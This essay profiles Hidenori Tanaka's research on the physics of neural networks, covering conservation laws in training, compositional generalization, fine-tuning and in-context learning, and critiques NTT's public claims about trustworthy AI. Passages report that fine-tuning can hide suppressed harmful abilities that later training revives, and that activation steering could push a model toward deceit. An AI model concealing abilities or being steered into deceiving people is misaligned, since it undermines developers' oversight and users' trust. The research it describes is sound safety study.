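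For a unit with batch normalization, the conserved quantity is the squared length of the vector of weights leading into it. The slope of the loss is always at right angles to this vector, so every finite step makes it longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is longer than the other sides. Weight decay makes it shorter. Writing θ for the vector and *g* for its gradient, Kunin and colleagues obtained

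d|θ|²/d*t* = −2λ|θ|² + η|*g*|²,

and compared the two terms to a centripetal and a centrifugal effect. When they balance, the vector keeps its length and turns at a constant rate of √(2λ/η), whatever the data.

The group checked its formulas on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with millions of weights. Individual weights moved erratically, but the combinations covered by the theory followed the predicted curves almost exactly. The version with batch normalization has 12,751 such combinations. When training includes momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the combinations should behave like masses on damped springs. Kunin and colleagues predicted that they would oscillate if the momentum was high enough, and they did at a setting of 0.99.

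The paper's formulas can predict a curve before training for only one of its three symmetries, the one that concerns the weights just before the final output. The formulas for the other two require the size of the gradient throughout training, which researchers can get only by running the training. None of the formulas gives the accuracy of the finished network.

The link to Noether was also still an analogy. Her theorem is usually applied to systems with inertia, and gradient flow has none. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, found the missing inertia in the step size. To a first approximation, weights *q* that move in steps of size η through a loss *f* obey

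(η/2) d²*q*/d*t*² + d*q*/d*t* = −∇*f*(*q*),

which is the equation for a particle of mass η/2 moving against friction, with the loss as its potential energy. Tanaka and Kunin, who was an intern at NTT during this work, could now ask whether the kinetic energy has the same symmetries as the loss. For scaling it doesn't. Doubling every weight along a path doubles the speed and quadruples the kinetic energy, while the loss stays the same. They called this mismatch kinetic symmetry breaking, and generalized Noether's theorem to describe how the formerly conserved quantity moves.

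In a network with normalization, only the direction of a weight vector affects the output. Tanaka and Kunin showed that this direction changes as if the gradient were divided by the vector's squared length. Large gradients lengthen the vector, which makes later steps smaller. The formula for this effect has the same form as the one in RMSProp, an algorithm that engineers designed to adjust the step size.

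To test the idea, they trained another image-recognition network, VGG-11, and in some runs reset the length of each vector after every step. This made almost no difference at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.03 the networks whose vector lengths could change were more accurate, as expected of an effect that depends on finite steps. Sanjeev Arora, Zhiyuan Li and Kaifeng Lyu had already studied how normalization adjusts the step size, but without momentum or weight decay.

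This is probably the most literal borrowing from physics in Tanaka's work on AI. Tanaka and Kunin argued that the broken symmetry helps networks learn, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a defect and tried to repair it. Their examples of symmetry breaking elsewhere include superconductors and ring attractors, both subjects of Tanaka's earlier papers. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) cites *Neural Mechanics* alongside later work on conservation laws by Sibylle Marcotte, Rémi Gribonval and Gabriel Peyré.

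### Small networks as laboratory animals

Conserved quantities reveal little about what a network has learned to do. To study that, Tanaka's group took a method from biology, where researchers work out mechanisms in flies and mice before looking for them in people. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana et al., 2023) calls this the "model experimental systems" approach. Maya Okawa, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Tanaka contributed equally to the paper.

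The group wanted to know why image generators can combine some ideas and not others. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, could draw lizards in colours that real lizards don't have, but when asked for a coloured panda it tended to change the background or the lighting. Because it is hard to know what such a model saw in training, the group designed a set of pictures with only eight kinds, each showing a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. They trained a small diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, on 5,000 pictures of four kinds: the large red circle and the three kinds that differ from it in one property. They then asked it to generate the other four kinds. Three simple classifiers judged shape, colour and size, and the score was the product of their probabilities.

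The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the 4th pass through the data, but drew almost everything in red until the 10th. Around the 20th, it could draw the blue combinations that differed from the training set by one property. The small blue triangle, which differed by two, appeared suddenly around the 40th. The order was the same with background colour as a fourth property.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a toy model. If a task needs *n* separate abilities, and the network acquires each with probability *p* at every step, the chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

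*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.05, the chance of having one particular ability after 20 steps is 64 per cent, but the chance of having all three is only 26 per cent. After 60 steps the figures are 95 and 87 per cent. The combined ability starts late and then catches up fast, although none of its parts changes suddenly.

Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, since adding the three probabilities instead of multiplying them gives a much smoother curve. Multiplying makes sense because a red triangle is wrong if someone asked for a blue one, but it means that a jump in performance needn't reflect an equally sudden change inside the network.

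The group repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties. The model learned the combinations in broadly the same order, except that it learned one of the new combinations before the ones it had trained on. Okawa and colleagues attributed this to the larger number of women in the photographs.

In one training set, a certain property appeared only in small triangles, and the model drew small triangles even when the instructions called for circles. Fine-tuning the model on the missing kinds of picture did not fix this.

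In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects a model's existing abilities. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Lubana conceived the project, Samyak Jain led the experiments and David Krueger was the main senior adviser. Tanaka advised and helped design the figures.

In the central experiment, a small language model learned to count the letter *a* in strings of letters. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model learned, roughly, to count the *a*s as before and add one, which gave the right answer. The group calls such an added step a "wrapper". They used pruning to test whether the original ability was still in the network, and after fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting just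 5 to 15 units brought it back.

Fine-tuning thus mostly hid the old ability without removing it. Jain and colleagues found the same with models that write short children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. One of these models put twists in 12 per cent of its stories, and in 56 per cent after 30 steps of training to include them. A comparison model that had not previously been trained on twists also started at 12 per cent, presumably because the automatic classifier sometimes detected twists where there were none, but it rose to only 31 per cent. However, fine-tuning did change how the model computed its answer when a higher learning rate was combined with data that offered no shortcut. The survival of hidden abilities matters for safety because developers often use fine-tuning to suppress harmful behaviour, and later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might bring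 that behaviour back.

Tanaka's group has since used the same approach on other questions. A 2024 paper studied step-by-step reasoning as a search for a path through a graph, and another paper, by Kento Nishi and others, examined what happens inside a model when someone edits a fact it has learned.

### From toy tasks to a real language model

The group's more recent work is about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies it in small models trained from scratch. Daniel Wurgaft and Lubana led the work, and Tanaka is fourth of six authors.

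The simplest of their three tasks uses imaginary urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. The model is given a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next. It can memorize the urns in its training data and identify which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the mixture from the balls drawn so far. Memorizing gives better predictions for urns in the training data, but estimating also works for new ones.

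The models switched between the two strategies in a regular way. With few urns they memorized. With many, they estimated. In between, they often began by estimating and later went over to memorizing, so that longer training made them worse with new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues describe this as a contest between fit and simplicity. In their theory, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

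γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − (*K*(M)ᵝ − *K*(G)ᵝ) log 2.

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much better memorizing fits the training data. *K*(M) and *K*(G) are the complexities of memorizing and of the general strategy, which the group estimated by compressing the code and data for each with ordinary file-compression programs. *K*(M) grows with the number of urns because a memorizer has to store every one. Early in training, the second term is larger and the model favors the general strategy. As *N* grows, the first term can become larger, which favors memorizing.

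The theory's only free parameters are α, β and γ. The group fitted them to part of the results from each set of training runs and predicted the rest. In the urn task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.97. In a second task, linear regression, the theory accounted for 97 per cent of the variation. It also correctly predicted that the time before a model starts to memorize grows faster than linearly with the number of urns, although the last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve.

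The maps of the two strategies look like a physicist's phase diagram, with a sharp boundary between regions, and the theory uses a few fitted parameters, as Tanaka's earlier papers did. But the theory starts from "rational analysis", a tradition in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible response given the available data and the learner's limits. Its measure of complexity comes from computer science.

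In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Eric Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues applied similar mathematics to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights. Bigelow and Wurgaft led the study, and Tanaka is sixth of seven authors. They asked the model whether it would say various things, and tried to make it answer as someone else, such as a person who believes that life has no meaning. One method was to put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The other was activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

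Bigelow and colleagues treat steering and examples as two ways of changing the model's belief about which character it should play. Steering shifts the starting belief, and each example adds evidence. The two effects add up on a log-odds scale, where the evidence from *N* examples grows as *N*¹⁻ᵅ. Log-odds of −4, 0 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 2, 50 and 98 per cent. A steady rise in evidence therefore has little visible effect at first, then changes the answers quickly. A little steering can move the point at which this happens. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five characters.

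This is the best evidence in Tanaka's recent work that ideas from toy tasks apply to real language models, but it is weaker than the correlation suggests. *N* is the number of training steps in the urn experiments but the number of examples in a prompt here, so the later study uses the form of the earlier theory without testing its claims about memorizing. Other researchers had already found in 2024 that such curves follow a power law in large models. Bigelow and colleagues also chose behaviours they expected the model to learn almost completely within 128 examples, and the main questions had only two possible answers. The theory might do much worse on a task with many plausible interpretations. An eight-billion-weight model is also small by the standards of late 2026.

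When Wurgaft and colleagues widened part of the network in the urn experiments, the penalty on complexity fell exponentially with width and the models memorized more. The number of urns at which a small model switches strategy therefore doesn't carry over to a large one, even if the tradeoff between fit and simplicity does. The regular fall in the penalty suggests one could extrapolate it to larger models, but the models in these experiments were tiny compared with commercial systems.

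Unlike the experimental results, the conservation laws follow from a network's design and hold at any size. But the design must have the right symmetry, and many language models use smooth functions in their units, for which the trade-off between *w*₁ and *w*₂ is no longer exact. Okawa and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that their experimental results were hypotheses to test on larger models, comparing them to mechanisms found in animals, which researchers can't apply directly to human medicine. The idea that fine-tuning covers up abilities has done fairly well by that standard, since Jain and colleagues cited two other groups that had reached similar conclusions with different experiments. The multiplicative account of sudden abilities has had less support, because the test on celebrity faces reproduced the pattern only in part.

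## The public case for a physics of AI

In talks and interviews, Tanaka argues for a physics of AI that would let people understand AI systems well enough to trust them, which is a larger goal than the papers attempt. Most of the record comes from NTT's own interviews, press releases and conferences. The reporters who covered the launch of the PAI Group in April 2025 heard Tanaka at an NTT event and quoted no outside critics.

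### How the aims changed

In 2020 Tanaka wanted to understand the brain and make artificial neural networks more efficient, aims that had little to do with trust. In *Computational Neuroscience*, an undated NTT Research interview from about the time of the SynFlow preprint, Tanaka described looking for "new quantitative experiments", because new data give theorists a chance to build new physics. Telescopes had provided such data for astrophysics, particle accelerators for particle physics and semiconductor technology for the physics of solids. Tanaka thought biological and artificial neural networks were now providing it too. In a July 2020 NTT Research press release, Tanaka said that the brain "sometimes rejects simple mathematical models". Tanaka's solution was to model the brain with a complex network first and then simplify that network, so at this stage the network was mainly a tool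 for neuroscience.

By 2024, Tanaka was presenting AI itself as the thing to explain. Tanaka (2024), in *Physics of Intelligence for Trustworthy and Green AI*, a talk at NTT's annual Upgrade conference, began with the idea that ChatGPT and similar systems had made intelligence "no longer unique to humans", although how they learn was still largely a mystery. The talk's title added trustworthiness to the earlier interest in efficiency. Tanaka's undated profile for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, calls the Harvard team the "Science of AI for Alignment" group. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. NTT's announcements don't use this name, so it may be a way of presenting the team to safety researchers rather than the name of a separate unit.

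When the PAI Group became independent in April 2025, NTT Research gave it a mission in three parts:

- to understand AI's mechanisms, so that developers can "integrate ethics from within, rather than through a patchwork of fine-tuning";
- to build controllable settings, as experimental physicists do, and watch step by step how AI learns and predicts;
- to repair trust between AI and the people who operate it, through "improved operations and data control".

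The first part is a natural response to the finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly hides old abilities without removing them, though the group has yet to show how to build ethics in "from within". The second part describes what the group was already doing. The third is so vague that no one can tell whether the group has achieved it.

In the same announcement, Tanaka said, "The key for AI to exist harmoniously alongside humanity lies in its trustworthiness". At that year's Upgrade conference, Tanaka and Lubana (2025) discussed the biases that models acquire from their training data. Fay Hazaveh Costa, a partner at the venture fund NTTVC, moderated the session, *What's in the Black Box?*

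Tanaka's more recent statements put the science first again. In July 2026 NTT Research quoted Tanaka as saying, "Our goal is to better understand how intelligence works", with no mention of trust or harmony. Besides the study of belief and steering, the group's new papers covered how language models organize emotions and how groups of models reach a biased consensus when they debate. But Tanaka's 2026 biography for the World Economic Forum still gives the goal as trustworthy, interpretable and energy-efficient AI, and adds an interest in education and psychiatry.

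### The argument

Put as an argument, the case that Tanaka and NTT make in these statements has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trained networks behave in regular ways, which researchers can study as they would a natural phenomenon.
2. Researchers can observe and alter anything inside a network.
3. Understanding how other systems work has let people engineer them better.
4. So understanding how networks work can help make AI trustworthy.

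### Are there laws to find?

Tanaka's papers, particularly *Neural Mechanics* and the work on in-context learning, give good evidence of regularities, but it is less clear that these amount to laws. Kazu Gomi, the chief executive of NTT Research, compared AI to a falling apple before Newton, when people could see that it dropped but didn't know the forces at work. But apples always fall in the same way, while engineers keep redesigning language models, so a rule about one design may fail for the next.

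NTT Research says on its page about the lab that it hopes for laws of AI comparable to Newton's *F* = *ma* and Einstein's *E* = *mc*². On the same page, Tanaka calls AI "this artificial organism that's emerging right now". The comparison to an organism is the better one. Biology has few equations that hold for every living thing, yet biologists have learned much about how particular organisms work, and some of what they find in flies also holds in people. A science of AI modeled on biology would be worth having even if it never found laws like Newton's or Einstein's.

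Peter Coveney of University College London and Roger Highfield of London's Science Museum doubt that researchers can learn much from current models. In *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* (2025), they write that these models can depend on "trillions of meaningless parameters" and "provide no mechanistic insights". Like Tanaka, they want more physics in AI, but they propose combining scientific theory with machine learning in new systems, while he tries to explain the kind of system that companies already build.

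Tanaka could reply that a single weight doesn't have to mean anything. You can learn almost nothing about a gas's temperature from the speed of one molecule, because temperature depends on the average energy of all the molecules. In *Neural Mechanics*, single weights moved erratically while certain combinations followed simple curves. Jain and colleagues recovered a hidden ability by deleting a few units, which would have been difficult if the network had no internal organization.

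Averages work for gases, though, because the molecules are interchangeable. Training gives a network's weights different functions, so a law about their averages could be exactly right and still not predict whether a chatbot will lie about a particular subject.

Venkatesh Murthy's question about explaining intelligent behaviour in physics terms would make a good objection, though Murthy didn't mean it as one. Tanaka can point to history for part of the answer. Modern AI owes its existence to insights from the physics of complex materials, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025). In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as valleys in an energy landscape, much like the landscape in Tanaka's work on gene drives. Given a damaged version of a memory, the network moves downhill until it reaches the complete one.

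That explains one mental ability in physical terms, but recalling a stored pattern is a long way from reasoning or holding a conversation. To explain how models choose between strategies, Tanaka's group drew its main idea from cognitive science. Tanaka seems comfortable with this, having told Chae and colleagues that a new field needs "people from diverse backgrounds". If "physics" includes whatever psychology and computer science can contribute, Murthy's question becomes easier to answer, but readers learn less from the name about what is distinctive in the research.

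### The "dream box"

Tanaka answers the complaint that AI is a black box by calling it a "dream box". Two outlets that covered the April 2025 conference reported the remark differently. Ubergizmo (2025) quoted him as saying that AI is "a dream box for the science of intelligence". Computer Weekly's *NTT Upgrade 2025* (2025) reported the much more defensible claim that AI "can be" one "if we really start to understand" how the neurons inside a model work.

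Neuroscientists don't have this kind of access to biological networks. The researchers studying the retina had recordings from only a few dozen of its internal cells, and the drug in the mouse experiment acted on the whole tissue. In an artificial network, a researcher can delete one unit, leave everything else unchanged and run the same input again.

But someone can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do. Developers who want to know what a model is doing often rely on its visible reasoning, the text it writes before answering. They would need that text much less if they could reliably interpret the model's internal activity.

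Tanaka could answer that this is a reason to do more research on internal mechanisms. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed. Access is also a problem, because companies keep the weights of many of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't examine how those models work inside. Tanaka's group did its steering experiments on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has released.

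### Steam engines and trust

In its launch announcement, NTT gave an odd example of science leading to better engineering. It wrote that the steam engine "informed our understanding of thermodynamics", which later made advanced semiconductors possible. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first theory of its efficiency until 1824. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century without the science behind them, much as developers now build AI.

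Carnot's work still gave engineers something that trial and error could not, which was a limit. In its modern form, the result is that an engine taking in heat at absolute temperature *T*ₕ and releasing it at *T*꜀ can turn at most

1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

of the heat into work. With steam at 450 kelvin (about 177°C) and surroundings at 300 kelvin (about 27°C), the limit is one third, however well someone builds the engine. The formula also points to a remedy, which is to use hotter steam.

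The best reply to the historical objection is that a theory can be useful even if it comes late. Tanaka's work includes one small example: the theory behind SynFlow explained why earlier pruning methods suddenly failed and how to prevent the failure. The group's safety work has not yet given developers a comparable rule.

The transistor would have been a better example for NTT, because its inventors at Bell Labs in 1947 could draw on an existing quantum theory of solids. Tanaka did mention it at the launch briefing, according to Byron Acohido's *My Take* (2025), a report for the website Last Watchdog. In Acohido's paraphrase, Tanaka traced a path from particle collisions at CERN to the theory of complex systems, which "helped birth the transistor". This order can't be right, because CERN was founded in 1954, after the transistor was invented, but Acohido may have garbled a spoken answer.

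A good theory of AI would not by itself make AI trustworthy. Steam boilers kept exploding long after Carnot, and inspections and construction codes probably did more than thermodynamics to stop the explosions. People have to apply the knowledge, and they can apply it badly. For example, the steering technique that Bigelow and colleagues studied could push a model towards honesty or deceit.

Making AI trustworthy also differs from persuading people to trust it. At the launch, Tanaka spoke about whether AI deserves to be trusted. Gomi said that the group "aims to demystify concerns and bias around AI solutions", which sounds more like reassuring customers. NTT sells technology services to large companies and would benefit if they worried less about AI. Research into mechanisms might well give them more reason to worry, as the fine-tuning results did.

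The conclusion is only that understanding *can help*, and this modest claim holds up. It is hard to see how anyone could rule out hidden dangerous abilities in a model without some knowledge of its mechanisms. The argument doesn't establish that physics will supply this knowledge sooner than other approaches, or that developers will act on it.

### The claim of recognition by NIST

In its launch announcement, NTT also cited outside recognition of the group's practical value. It said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had "recognized" a "bias-removal algorithm" for large language models for its "scientific and practical insights". Acohido instead reported that "recent U.S. AI safety guidelines" had cited Tanaka's research on the limits of fine-tuning. Neither NTT nor Acohido named the document or the paper.

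The fine-tuning study by Jain and colleagues matches Acohido's description but contains no algorithm for removing bias. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a 2023 paper led by Lubana with Tanaka as last author, comes closer to matching both the description and NTT's claim. Lubana and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can leave an image classifier relying on misleading cues, and proposed a training method to correct this. NTT's claim, however, is about language models.

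The obvious NIST publications don't settle the matter. None of the 50 endnotes in NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) lists a known paper of Tanaka's. The draft's warning that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards cites one paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues and another by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. The revised draft (2025) cites the same two papers on this point. The alphabetical reference list in NIST's March 2025 report on attacks against machine-learning systems (NIST, 2025) has no entry under Samyak Jain or Lubana.

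NIST has published other guidance on AI, so the claim may still be true, but it is unconfirmed until NTT names the document. If the "recognition" turns out to be a citation, it would show that someone at NIST found the paper relevant, which is much weaker than endorsing an algorithm.

### Claims that go beyond physics

At the launch, Tanaka also made broader claims about AI and society that don't depend on the research. Several are known only from reporters' paraphrases.

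Computer Weekly reported that Tanaka considered it beyond question that AI will become more intelligent than people, while Ubergizmo reported the more limited claim that AI will surpass human intelligence "in many dimensions". Neither quoted him directly. Many AI researchers make the same forecast, and progress since April 2025 has made it seem less bold. But Tanaka's experiments on small models provide no particular evidence for it, and being a physicist doesn't make him an authority on it.

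Acohido reports that Tanaka describes chatbots as "new citizens". The one full sentence Acohido quotes is conditional: if chatbots are new citizens, "what kind of person do we want?" Acohido interprets this to mean that chatbots are not sentient but already influence how people communicate and make decisions. Tanaka admitted to "talking a lot lately" to ChatGPT and Grok, and worried about "what kind of person we're unconsciously turning it into". Ubergizmo paraphrases him as warning that AI could reinforce political and social polarization.

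This worry is reasonable, but it can be stated without the word "citizen". Citizens answer for what they do, so calling a chatbot a citizen could obscure the fact that the company that trains and sells it is responsible for it. Acohido also writes that Tanaka wants to approach questions such as what it means to be kind "mathematically". Mathematics can help researchers measure whether a model has a given trait, and the study of belief and steering is a start on that, but mathematics can't determine which traits a model ought to have.

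"We need to treat AI a bit like parenting", Tanaka told the briefing, adding, "We need to guide it." The comparison fits awkwardly with the rest of the case. Parents teach by example and correction, which resembles fine-tuning, the method NTT wants to improve on. They also can't look inside a child's head, whereas the "dream box" is meant to let developers look inside a model.

The contrast between Japanese and Western attitudes is the least documented of these claims. Ubergizmo reported that Tanaka contrasted dystopian Western stories about AI with a more optimistic Japanese view. Computer Weekly mentioned only that Tanaka talked about the development of robotics and AI in Japan. Neither outlet cited a survey, and popular stories are weak evidence of what most people in a country think. Greater optimism in Japan also wouldn't show that the optimists are right. The contrast might explain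 why Tanaka talks so much about harmony, but Gomi also spoke of "a harmonious path forward" in the launch announcement, so the word may come from NTT as much as from Tanaka.
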